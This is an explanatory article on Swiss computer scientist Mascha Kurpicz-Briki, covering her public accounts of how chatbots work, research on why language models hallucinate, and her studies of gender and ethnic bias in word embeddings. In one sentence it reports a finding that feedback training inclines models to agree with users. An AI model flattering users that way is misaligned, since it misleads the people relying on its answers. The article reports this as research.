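# Mascha Kurpicz-Briki on the limits and risks of large language models

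## Who is Mascha Kurpicz-Briki, and how does she explain language models to the public?

Mascha Kurpicz-Briki is a professor of data engineering at the Bern University of Applied Sciences in Biel, Switzerland. She works on natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, and especially on the social prejudices found in language models. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Chatbots and translation tools use such programs. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, she has explained the technology to people outside the field in interviews, magazine articles, talks and a short book.

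### Career and present roles

She took her doctorate at the University of Neuchâtel on energy-efficient cloud computing, which means running programs in shared data centres with less electricity. She received the degree in 2016, according to AMLD, a machine-learning conference that listed her among its speakers in 2020. She then spent a few years in industry, in open-source engineering, cloud computing and analytics, according to Bern University of Applied Sciences' profile *Prof. Dr. Mascha Kurpicz-Briki*, and led several IT projects there before she moved to Biel. Her research since then has mainly been on measuring and reducing bias in language models, and on language processing for health care, especially mental health.

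Her biographies differ slightly on her rank. On a page with the same title, the University of Bern lists her as co-lead of the Applied Machine Intelligence research group and of the Generative AI Lab, both at the Bern University of Applied Sciences. Her employer's profile lists her as deputy lead of the research group. Both versions were still available in spring 2026, so the difference cannot be used to date a promotion.

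She also founded a company, Makubri Technologies Sàrl (a Swiss limited liability company), according to the organisers of an online talk in May 2026. They introduced her on Meetup as a keynote speaker and author, and said she develops formats to make AI "understandable and engaging". Explaining AI is apparently part of her business as well as her university post.

### The public record

The earliest interview, *Künstliche Intelligenz wird die gesamte Gesellschaft verändern*, is undated. Back interviewed Kurpicz-Briki and her colleague Erik Graf for the trade magazine *Technik und Wissen*, almost certainly before ChatGPT, since Graf remarks that every chatbot built for conversation had failed spectacularly. Kurpicz-Briki gave the weather report as an example of text that machines could generate without trouble, because its structure is much the same every day and only certain words change.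 She said machines had difficulty with things such as satire, humour and an angry or fearful undertone.

On 11 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Jacobi (2023) interviewed Kurpicz-Briki for the regional pages of a newspaper. The newspaper had asked the chatbot about the Oberaargau, a region in the north-east of the canton of Bern, and received a good deal of nonsense about vineyards and a mountain railway. Jacobi wanted to know why. Of Kurpicz-Briki's shorter statements, this interview gives the plainest account of how a chatbot works, and it is addressed to people who may never have used one.

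Two items for people in public administration followed. In a podcast of 17 March 2023, she and the data scientist Matthias Stürmer discussed AI in government offices and courts. SocietyByte, her university's online science magazine, published an abridged transcript, *We need to remove bias from language models* (2023). She also spoke at TRANSFORM 2023, a conference on AI in the public sector. Her slides, *Potenziale und Diskriminierungsrisiken in KI-Anwendungen*, contain diagrams, examples and headings, but not whatever she added aloud. By then, Bern University of Applied Sciences was presenting her as its commentator on AI. It did so in *What if robots take over the world?* (2023), a story of 11 May that doesn't quote her, so its title isn't evidence of her own view.

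Her book came out in December 2023, and three articles followed in 2024. Kurpicz-Briki's *More than a chatbot* (2024), which borrows the book's title, appeared on 12 March and addresses companies that are thinking of using AI. Kurpicz-Briki's *Gesellschaftliche Stereotype in Sprachmodellen* (2024) appeared in *Frauenfragen*, the magazine of Switzerland's Federal Commission for Women's Issues, and introduces its readers to bias in language models. Kurpicz-Briki's *Bedrohung, Befreiung und Beziehung* (2024), on AI in the cinema, appeared on 2 October. It mostly summarises a study by Nadine Hammele, who sorted Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s into stories of threat, liberation and relationship. In 29 of the films, an AI endangers a whole society or individuals. Kurpicz-Briki describes these plots without discussing how likely they are.

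Her latest dated statement is a written interview published on 25 March 2026, *Women in AI and Data Science* (2026), in SocietyByte, a magazine for general readers. The interview is about the small share of women in technical professions and hardly covers how language models work. The online talk of 18 May 2026 was scheduled to last 45 minutes, including questions, and its organisers invited the general public, personnel managers, AI developers and policy makers. Their announcement says the talk is about bias in AI for recruitment and in common language models, but does not quote her.

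That makes eight items in her own words that can be dated, including one book and one set of slides, over a little more than three years. Half appeared in her employer's magazine, and of the people who interviewed her in those years, only Jacobi worked for an outside publication, so she has seldom had to answer a hostile question in print. The list is incomplete. SocietyByte's *Entries by Mascha Kurpicz-Briki* also includes, among others, her interview of the researcher Roger A. Søraa and a piece with Caroline Straub on digital recruiting tools, which is probably later than the film article because it is listed above it. With so few items, her silence on a subject does not show that she has no opinion on it.

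### The book

Springer published *More than a Chatbot: Language Models Demystified* as an e-book on 6 December 2023 and in softcover a day later. The 128-page book has seven chapters and 63 illustrations. Kurpicz-Briki wrote it for readers without a technical background who wonder how ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, works, and she uses mathematics only where the explanation needs it. Its stated aim is to help readers understand the technology and join the public discussion with confidence. Bern University of Applied Sciences' *How does a chatbot work?* (2023) announced four themes: the fundamentals of AI, the development of language models, their limitations (including stereotypes), and how humans and chatbots will work together. The publisher's description adds the question of whether chatbots truly understand humans.

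*Demystifying language models*, a long article on the trade site TechHQ, follows the order of the book's chapters, from machine learning and neural networks through the numerical representation of words to bias and the future of work. It recommends the book warmly and raises no objections, so it is a useful summary but rather weak evidence of how critical readers received the book.

Kurpicz-Briki also applies the idea of the uncanny valley to chatbots. In 1970, the Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until shortly before full likeness, when the sympathy turns into unease. Users therefore accept designs more readily when they can clearly tell them from a human being. It is not obvious that this carries over to chatbots, since Mori had bodies and movements in mind and a window of text has neither. A few months later, in her article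 for companies, Kurpicz-Briki described a nearly opposite danger, that people in a humanlike conversation may assume an intention to communicate, which automatically generated text cannot have. Either worry would favour a chatbot that nobody can mistake for a person.

### From the recipe to the next word

She starts explaining the technology with ordinary software, which she compares in the TRANSFORM slides to cooking, where ingredients and specific instructions give a result. A programmer who writes a payroll program knows the rule for each deduction and spells it out, and the computer applies it to the figures. This works as long as somebody can state the rule, but nobody can state one for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, at least not in terms of the brightness of individual pixels.

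Machine learning avoids this difficulty by using examples. Kurpicz-Briki illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs in the newspaper interview, the slides and the article for companies. Developers collect many such pictures as training data, each labelled with the animal it shows. A training procedure, also ordinary software, adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. The model can then classify a new picture as "cat" or "dog". She insists on calling this last step a "prediction" because the answer can be wrong. A system that classifies 90 per cent of cases correctly may bring great benefits in one setting and be unacceptable in another.

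Text needs one further step, since a computer cannot calculate with the word "cat" as such. The slides show the solution, a word embedding: a list of numbers, for instance 300 of them, that stands for the word. Training arranges these lists so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. On her slide cat, dog and horse form one cluster, and thunderstorm and storm another. Differences between the lists can carry meaning too. If one subtracts the numbers for "woman" from those for "man", the result is roughly the same as for "king" minus "queen":

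man − woman ≈ king − queen

A program can use this to complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to …". (The slides go on at once to analogies that encode prejudice.)

A single fixed list of numbers per word can't distinguish between "orange" the fruit and "orange" the colour. Newer models therefore recompute the numbers for each sentence, using a method called self-attention. In the book, Kurpicz-Briki illustrates it with a sentence about a field of strawberries that includes the words "and it is so beautiful!" For each word, the model calculates how much weight to give every other word and combines their numbers accordingly. Here "it" refers to the field, so "field" receives more weight, even though several words separate the two.

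When the examples are texts, nobody has to write the labels. In her article for *Frauenfragen*, she describes masked language modelling, in which the training procedure hides single words in a text and the model has to predict them. The hidden word serves as the label. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from a similar exercise in which the missing word is always the next one. The comparison with cats and dogs works well here, except that a picture of a cat has one correct label, while a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations, and the label is just the one that appeared in that text.

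She told Jacobi that, put simply, the bot forms sentences by calculating the probability of which word comes next, and that the words will be different in a different context. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The middle column shows the probabilities a model might assign to the next word after "The farmer milks the", and the right-hand column shows the probabilities when the sentence "There are no cattle up here." comes first.

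| Next word | Without the extra sentence | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| cow | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| goat | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| sheep | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| all other words together | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The program now picks a word. If it always takes the most probable one, it writes "cow" in the first case and "goat" in the second. Many chatbots draw at random in proportion to the probabilities instead, and then about one answer in eight would have a goat even without the extra sentence, which is one reason why the same question can produce different replies. The program adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the word after it. Suppose that "every" has a probability of 0.30 after "The farmer milks the cow". The two-word continuation "cow every" then has a probability of 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and a longer answer is simply a longer product of this kind. (Real systems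 work with fragments of words as well as whole ones, which changes nothing in the principle.)

A language model learns its word probabilities through training. Suppose the next word in the training text is "cow", and the model at first gives it a probability of only 0.50. A common measure of the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 0.69. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, which would be about 0.22 at a probability of 0.80. Repeating these adjustments over an enormous amount of text produces a program whose sentences are, in Kurpicz-Briki's phrase, combinations of words that are statistically plausible. She told Jacobi that this is in principle pure statistics and that "artificial intelligence" is not really the right name for it. She prefers "augmented intelligence", for a tool that supports people.

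Makers of chatbots then add a second stage of training. *Wie gestaltet man einen Chatbot wie ChatGPT?* (Hodel, 2023) explains to lay readers that sensible solutions receive a positive rating in this stage. In training on human feedback, people supply the ratings, often by choosing the better of two answers. The model still writes word by word, but this training shifts its probabilities towards the kind of answer that the raters preferred, so they no longer depend only on which words usually followed one another in the original texts. Kurpicz-Briki left this stage out of her answer to Jacobi, though she warned twice in two replies that she was simplifying.

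## Why does she say chatbots state falsehoods, and how far does her account still hold?

Jacobi first asked Kurpicz-Briki why ChatGPT had got the Oberaargau so wrong. She replied that such a bot is meant to give answers that are as humanlike as possible, not factually correct ones. It can draw only on its training data, she said, and cannot assess whether any of that is true. Its style may be flawless, but the content is secondary. When Jacobi later raised the danger of misinformation, Kurpicz-Briki named two possible causes of false answers: mistakes in the training data, and wrong connections made when the bot misinterprets individual pieces of data.

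She called the bot's workings "pure statistics". She also told Jacobi that the term "artificial intelligence" goes back to the idea of creating an intelligence that can compete with the human kind, and that we are still far from that. So far, she said, we can build only clever tools for quite clearly defined tasks. These claims need separate tests, since a program that works by statistics can be accurate, and one that makes many mistakes can still be very capable.

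In her article for companies, fourteen months later, Kurpicz-Briki still lists incorrect training data as a cause, but adds that information is often wrong even when nothing in the training data explains the mistake. Even experts find it very difficult, if not impossible, to say why a model generated a particular sentence. She is most troubled by falsehoods written in eloquent language and without references. She also warns that readers may assume an intention to communicate behind the text, citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors. Her one concrete example, identified in a footnote, is false answers about the 2023 Swiss elections.

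### The Swiss election answers

The footnote cites a news story by SRF, a Swiss public broadcaster that took part in the research. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation concerned with algorithms, ran the project with SRF, the broadcaster RTS and the non-profit AI Forensics. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics published the full results that December in *Generative AI and elections* (2023).

The researchers tested Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot now called Copilot, on the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held in October 2023. Academics and data journalists helped write questions that a voter might type, such as how to vote and who was standing. Between 21 August and 2 October, automated browsers with Swiss or German internet addresses put these questions to the chatbot in its default setting. Microsoft's barriers against automated access limited the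 team to 867 of its 3,515 prepared prompts. Repeated runs produced 5,759 question-answer pairs. (*A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* (Romano, Angius and colleagues, 2024) describes the public version of the data, which has 5,561.) Thirteen coders then classified 1,374 of the answers.

| Election | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 744 | 129 (17%) | 382 (51%) | 233 (31%) |
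| Bavaria | 359 | 150 (42%) | 113 (31%) | 96 (27%) |
| Hesse | 271 | 137 (51%) | 43 (16%) | 91 (34%) |
| All | 1,374 | 416 (30%) | 538 (39%) | 420 (31%) |

The 17 per cent for Switzerland includes some useful answers, because the coders counted an answer as evasive if it merely carried a disclaimer. The error rates are more informative. Errors affected 37 per cent of the German answers, 24 per cent of the French and 20 per cent of the English, although English is not an official language in any of the three places. But the prompts were not a sample of what voters really ask, and some encouraged made-up answers, such as a request to explain the corruption allegations against a named politician.

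Some of these mistakes probably come from the training data. For Hesse, the chatbot often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. Older texts mention him often. Other mistakes fit Kurpicz-Briki's description better. The chatbot falsely accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a lobby group, financed by drug companies, to promote the legalisation of cannabis. When the researchers repeated a prompt of this kind, they never got the same story twice, which is roughly what one would expect from a program that samples from plausible continuations, none of them based on an actual report.

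But the example is a poor fit for her complaint about missing references, because Bing Chat searched the web and linked to its sources. Wrong answers linked to SRF and to ch.ch, the Swiss authorities' information portal, both of which had the facts right. Poll figures often differed from those on the page the chatbot cited. In these cases the output was false even though the correct text was available to the model.

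Microsoft promised corrections. When AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested the chatbot again after the elections, it gave more accurate poll figures and refused to recommend channels on the messaging service Telegram. But two out of three prompts about corruption still produced an invented scandal.

### Why correct training data would not be enough

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, after its first stage of training, a model would still make things up even if every sentence in its training data were true. This supports what Kurpicz-Briki wrote in 2024 about errors without a source, and it makes the "wrong connections" of her 2023 answer more precise.

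Their proof turns the writing of text into a sorting task, much like her cats and dogs. Take a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training texts and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model itself can do the sorting: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

share of false output ≥ 2 × (share of test statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

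Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In this case, a calibrated model produces accepted statements about as often as the training texts do.

If the model accepts some falsehoods, each has a probability above 1/E, so their share of the model's output is at least as large as their share of all falsehoods. If it rejects some true statements, a calibrated model must still produce rejected statements about as often as those true ones occur in the training texts. The rejected true statements are few, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of this output must be false. Adding the two shares of false output gives the bound, which includes a factor of 2 because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

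For example, if somebody's birthday is missing from the training texts, the model has no pattern to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. But it has learned that sentences about birthdays contain a date, so it supplies one. Counting the facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. It will rarely get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear constantly. The training texts presumably mention the sights of the Oberaargau rarely, so a model is more likely to get those wrong than a capital.

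The bound applies only to calibrated models, so it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Developers could use the later stages of training to move a model in that direction, and to some extent they do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, blame the usual tests for the slow progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would score higher.

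They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, and the answer counted only if the two versions agreed. The models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who chooses models by accuracy alone would reject the remedy. This account is convenient for OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, because it puts part of the blame on public benchmarks, but its arithmetic of guessing is correct.

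Kurpicz-Briki's statement that a chatbot aims at humanlike answers and not at facts fairly describes the first stage. It is too simple for a finished product, because developers select for correct answers but give no credit for admitting ignorance. Her explanation is still in use. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a September 2026 primer for life scientists, also attributes errors to models continuing text in a plausible way. It adds that training on human feedback causes errors too, by making models inclined to agree with the user.

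Her other explanation is that the data themselves contain mistakes. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything the source documents may contain. By that definition, a model that copies an error from Wikipedia does not hallucinate. For a newspaper reader, though, it makes no difference whether the chatbot copied the error or made it up.

### Error rates and cited sources since 2023

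Hallucination has become much rarer in the best models. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions from several fields. Scores run from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and abstentions count as zero. The best models then scored slightly above 0, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. By autumn 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company had removed questions that had become too easy, so the true improvement is probably larger.

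On the same benchmark, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. A rate of 4 per cent therefore means that when Gemini 4 Argon does not answer correctly, it almost always abstains or gives only a partial answer. Models have improved less at answering correctly than at holding back wrong answers, and the highest accuracy of any model is 68 per cent.

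Models now differ so widely in how often they invent answers that "chatbots make things up" is no longer a useful statement without the name of the model. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, biologists asked 57 models about 200 species of microbe that do not exist, and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models invented a classification in about a third of cases, but the rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano to 92 per cent for a small model from the Llama family.

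In 2024, Kurpicz-Briki noted that many tools lacked search and references. Both are now common, but they have introduced errors of their own. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reports that a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems and almost half had a significant fault of some kind, most often in sourcing. The EBU and BBC also found differences between products, with significant sourcing faults in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers and in under 25 per cent for each of the other assistants.

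In summer 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots did better, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In the same month, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) got false claims about wars and AI-generated images from several models, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. These results are compatible, because chatbots can do better than search engines and still state falsehoods.

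A reference helps only if the source is good and somebody reads it. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports a case in which the source was the problem. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Search also cannot answer a question whose answer nobody has published, which is why Kalai and colleagues expect the incentive to guess to remain even when chatbots can search.

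### Does prediction rule out understanding?

The phrase "pure statistics" suggests that chatbots understand nothing. Kurpicz-Briki did not tell Jacobi this, but others have drawn that conclusion. Bender and the information theorist Chirag Shah argued that chatbots lack any awareness of the information they provide, according to Mind Matters' *Why We Should Not Trust Chatbots As Sources of Information* (2022). The argument is roughly that a language model has access only to words, not to the things they stand for, and has no purpose in speaking, so it can learn only which words go together. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics similarly argue that such models only approximate meaning through syntax and must therefore make errors.

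Kalai and colleagues reply to part of this by pointing out that every human speaker also produces one word at a time. Mathematically, one can describe any source of text, including a person who understands every sentence, by the probability of each next word. Someone who has read that there are no cattle on the mountain will also expect "goat" rather than "cow" after "The farmer milks the". So we can know that a system predicts words without knowing how it arrives at its predictions, and the dispute about understanding is about how it does so.

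Kalai and colleagues cite research, including a 2022 study by Kadavath and others, in which numbers computed inside a model help predict whether its answer is correct. A model may therefore contain information about its own reliability that never reaches the reader. This is some evidence against a strict reading of Kurpicz-Briki's remark that the bot cannot assess what is true. It does not refute her, because those numbers might only reflect how well the training texts support a statement, in which case a common error would also appear reliable.

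A small experiment in the same paper also shows how little the word "statistics" explains. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Both models predict text, so if pure statistics explained the first model's failure, the second should have failed too. Part of the difficulty is that the models receive the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters, and writing out the steps overcomes this.

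Her narrower point from 2024, that generated text has no intention to communicate behind it, still holds, because a signal of reliability is not an intention to communicate. Her claim of "pure statistics" is weaker, at least if it is meant to exclude every kind of understanding. She did not hold to it strictly herself, since a bot that "misinterprets" data, as she put it to Jacobi, could presumably also interpret them. Her position on explanation holds up better. The theory of hallucination predicts that a model will get rare birthdays wrong, but it cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

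### Clever tools for clearly defined tasks

Her doubts about machine intelligence were reasonable and ordinary for January 2023. Hodel, a scholar at the University of Bern, also told lay readers that year that such systems only seem intelligent. ChatGPT had just failed on the geography of a Swiss region, and much of the excitement around it rested on its style. But even then, the phrase "clearly defined tasks" did not quite fit ChatGPT. It was not built to advertise the Oberaargau, yet it produced slogans for several target groups within moments, which Kurpicz-Briki mentioned to Jacobi as a strength. She also thought that image generators could create something truly unique.

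The remark is wrong about AI today. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, describes a single system that handles software engineering, cybersecurity, science and office work. The model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Its score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on her remark, because this benchmark places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the task for itself. The model beat the human baseline for efficiency that OpenAI had set in 96 per cent of the levels. A program that can do this is not confined to clearly defined tasks and is no longer "far from" competing with human intelligence.

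Someone who relied on the interview now would therefore expect too little of the best models and, on many factual questions, distrust them more than the measurements justify. She is hardly to blame for this, since she said "not yet" about the state of the technology in January 2023, made no prediction, and added in the same interview that it had developed very quickly in recent years.

She has apparently neither defended nor withdrawn the remark in print since. According to SocietyByte, she and Stürmer discussed in the March 2023 podcast why "augmented intelligence" fits better than "artificial intelligence". She recommended "augmented intelligence" again in 2024, and the University of Bern's undated profile still uses the term to describe her work. But the term now expresses a view of what AI should be for, and one can hold that view regardless of what the machines can do.

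## How does she say social prejudice gets into language models, and can it be removed?

Kurpicz-Briki argues in her 2024 article for *Frauenfragen* that because society produces the training data for language models, the data contain its stereotypes along with its useful knowledge. Training takes so much text that nobody can check it by hand or rule out unsuitable examples. Through masked language modelling, the model learns whatever associations the texts contain, and the translation tools and chatbots that use the model can repeat them.

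On this account, prejudice comes from a model's normal training rather than from a malfunction. If the training texts mostly call nurses "she", a model that predicts "she" makes fewer errors than one that gives both pronouns equal chances. It learns this the same way it learns to predict "cow" after "The farmer milks the".

She told Jacobi in January 2023 that no text is free of values. A hundred years ago, she said, most Europeans were probably unaware of their colonialist attitude, and people today also hold ideologically coloured views without noticing. If so, people checking even a small collection of texts by hand would miss some prejudices because they share them.

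Her best examples come from machine translation. Most German nouns for people have a male and a female form, so a program that translates "the student" has to choose between "der Schüler" and "die Schülerin". When she wrote the article, a well-known translation tool made these choices:

| English | German translation | Form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| the smart student | der kluge Schüler | male |
| the ugly student | die hässliche Schülerin | female |
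| I am a professor | Ich bin ein Professor | male |
| I am a medical assistant | Ich bin eine medizinische Assistentin | female |

The English doesn't indicate anyone's gender, so only the adjective or the occupation can have determined which gendered form the tool used. A tool that showed both forms would avoid the guess, but the associations in its model would remain.

Two other examples in the article fit the argument about texts less closely. A large American technology company (Amazon, according to the footnote) wanted software to preselect job applicants, and the software learned to prefer men because most of the past applications came from men. That explanation is incomplete, since a model also needs some indication of which applications succeeded. The other example is a British online passport service, investigated by the BBC, that was twice as likely to tell darker-skinned women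 as light-skinned men that their photographs broke the rules. This is a failure of image recognition that could have happened without any prejudiced text.

She also told Jacobi about a chatbot that gave men and women different tasks in a story set in a technology company. The example comes from SocietyByte's *Hi ChatGPT, are you biased?* (2022), in which the experimenters asked ChatGPT for a short story about the working day of a 24-year-old in New Jersey and changed only the first name. *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024) instead fixed the occupation and let ChatGPT choose the main character. In 2,102 stories about 66 occupations, 66 per cent of the main characters were women. The two results don't conflict, but a model that only mirrored older texts would be unlikely to produce so many female main characters, unless the list of occupations leaned heavily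 towards women's jobs. Later stages of training may have shifted the choice of character.

### How researchers measure bias in word embeddings

Single examples can't show whether an association is systematic, so Kurpicz-Briki used the word embedding association test in her own research. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the test in 2017 and modelled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words such as "math" and "man". Their version measures the distance between two words in the embedding instead of reaction time.

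The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The test needs two groups of target words, for instance male and female first names, and two sets of attribute words, for instance career words (A) and family words (B). Each name w receives a score:

s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w to the words in A − mean cosine similarity of w to the words in B

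The effect size, d, compares the two groups of names:

d = (mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 2) / standard deviation of all scores

Suppose that two male names score 0.2 and 0.1, and two female names score −0.1 and −0.2. The group means are 0.15 and −0.15, a difference of 0.3. Dividing this by the sample standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.183, gives a d of about 1.64, which means the male names lie much closer to the career words than the female names do.

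The difference could still be due to chance. To check, a program shuffles the names into new groups many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Real tests use longer lists, but the four names here can form two pairs in only six ways, counting which pair comes first, and one of the six is the real grouping. The probability of so large a difference by chance (the p-value) is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

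### Her studies of 2020 and 2021

By 2020, researchers had applied the test mostly to English. In *Social stereotypes in pre-trained language models*, Kurpicz-Briki summarises her 2020 study, which extended it to German and French using the most common first names in each of the two Swiss language regions. She also designed a new test based on the fields of study in Switzerland with the highest and lowest shares of women. In line with enrolment figures, the German embeddings linked the fields with the highest shares to female words and those with the lowest to male words. Another new word list used ideas about the sexes from an eighteenth-century document, and the embeddings reflected these ideas too.

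Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni (2021), in *A World Full of Stereotypes?*, extended the tests to Italian and Swedish. They used fastText, a freely available set of embeddings trained on web pages and Wikipedia, because developers often build ready-made embeddings into their products. The program reshuffled the words 100,000 times for each test. The table combines their results with the 2020 results.

| Association tested | German and French (2020) | Italian (2021) | Swedish (2021) |
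|---|---|---|---|
| Local or foreign names with pleasant or unpleasant words | found in both | found (p = 0.012) | found (p = 0.040) |
| Male or female names with career or family words | found in German, partly in French | found (p = 0.019) | not found (p = 0.126) |
| Mathematics or arts with male or female words | not found | found (p = 0.04995) | found (p < 0.001) |
| Science or arts with male or female words | not found | not found (p = 0.492) | found (p = 0.002) |

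In three further tests, Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni compared common Swiss names such as Peter and Ursula with names common in Kosovo, North Macedonia and Turkey, such as Egzon and Fatma. In the German embeddings, the two groups differed in their association with pleasant versus unpleasant words (p = 0.002). They also differed in their association with business terms versus words such as "arbeitslos" (unemployed) and "Sozialhilfe" (welfare), both for men's names (p = 0.0003) and for women's (p = 0.003).

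They concluded from the differences between languages that bias depends on culture. They explain the Swedish result by noting that 83 per cent of mothers in Sweden work full-time, against 30 per cent in Germany. This is plausible, but four languages are very little evidence, and they cite other research in which Swedish embeddings did link midwives with women and physics teachers with men. Word choice also affects the results, since translators had to replace some English terms, and grammatical gender can distort the measure. In Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, only one of five tests found a bias. Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni suggest this is because a small, uniform body of text contains less prejudice. An equally good explanation is that embeddings based on 3,695 Wikipedia articles are too crude for the test to detect bias.

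The effect sizes have a more serious problem. With two groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2, because moving the groups apart also increases the standard deviation. The paper reports 3.08 and 3.14 for two versions of the Italian career test and 3.74 for the Swedish one. For the Swiss men's names, it reports an effect size of only 0.02 alongside the p-value of 0.0003, which is hardly possible under the printed formulas with sixteen names. At least some of the effect sizes must be wrong or calculated with a different formula. The p-values may still be correct, and the general finding agrees with other research, but these figures are not a reliable way to rank languages by the strength of their prejudice.

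### From an association to discrimination

A biased embedding can harm people only through the software that uses it. SocietyByte's *When Mehmet and Peter are not the same* (2021), the lay account of the second study, says the effects on software are "not yet fully understood". *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025), which Kurpicz-Briki co-wrote, examined 32 studies and points to evidence that bias measured in a model does not always correlate strongly with bias in the tasks people use it for. Likewise, reducing a model's bias on an association test may not reduce bias in those tasks.

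There is also evidence that bias in embeddings can carry over into decisions. Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni cite a 2020 experiment by Papakyriakopoulos and others, who used embeddings they knew to be biased to train a program to judge whether texts were positive or negative. The program's ratings of typical names from different populations showed the same bias. But an employer cannot tell from the size of d how many applicants will suffer from such bias. Somebody has to test the finished software to find that out.

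In her 2024 article, Kurpicz-Briki warns that deleting names and gender from an application may not remove prejudice, because a model can link apparently harmless words, such as interests or hobbies, to one gender and use them as proxies.

Suppose a company used to hire 20 per cent of its male applicants and 10 per cent of its equally qualified female ones. Women made up 90 per cent of the applicants who listed horse riding as a hobby and 30 per cent of the rest. If riding itself made no difference, the company hired 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 per cent of the riders and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 per cent of the other applicants. A model trained on these hiring records will still rate riders lower after names and gender are removed, because riding is a proxy for gender. If hobbies were deleted too, the model would rely on other proxies, and some of those, such as an engineering degree, are also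 relevant to the job.

Language models do make such inferences. At the Technical University of Denmark, Sara Sterlie asked ChatGPT to describe the hobbies of high-school students with girls' and boys' names. According to ECMI's *Lyngby. Researchers surprised by gender stereotypes in ChatGPT* (2024), an unusually large number of the girls in the 400 answers volunteered with animals, while the boys were keen on technology and science. Models also infer who a person is from their hobbies. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* reports that journalists asked Apertus, a public Swiss language model, to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games. It described a thirty-year-old man from Zurich. For a cleaner with three children and a love of cooking, it described a Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. These are two anecdotes about invented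 characters, not hiring decisions, but they show that the models make associations a recruiting tool could use. In September 2026, researchers were still studying the question for German résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026).

The review takes the idea further than her article does. It mentions proxies that people would hardly notice, such as how an applicant moves a computer mouse, and groups that discrimination law may not protect, such as single parents.

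### The BIAS project and the Debiaser

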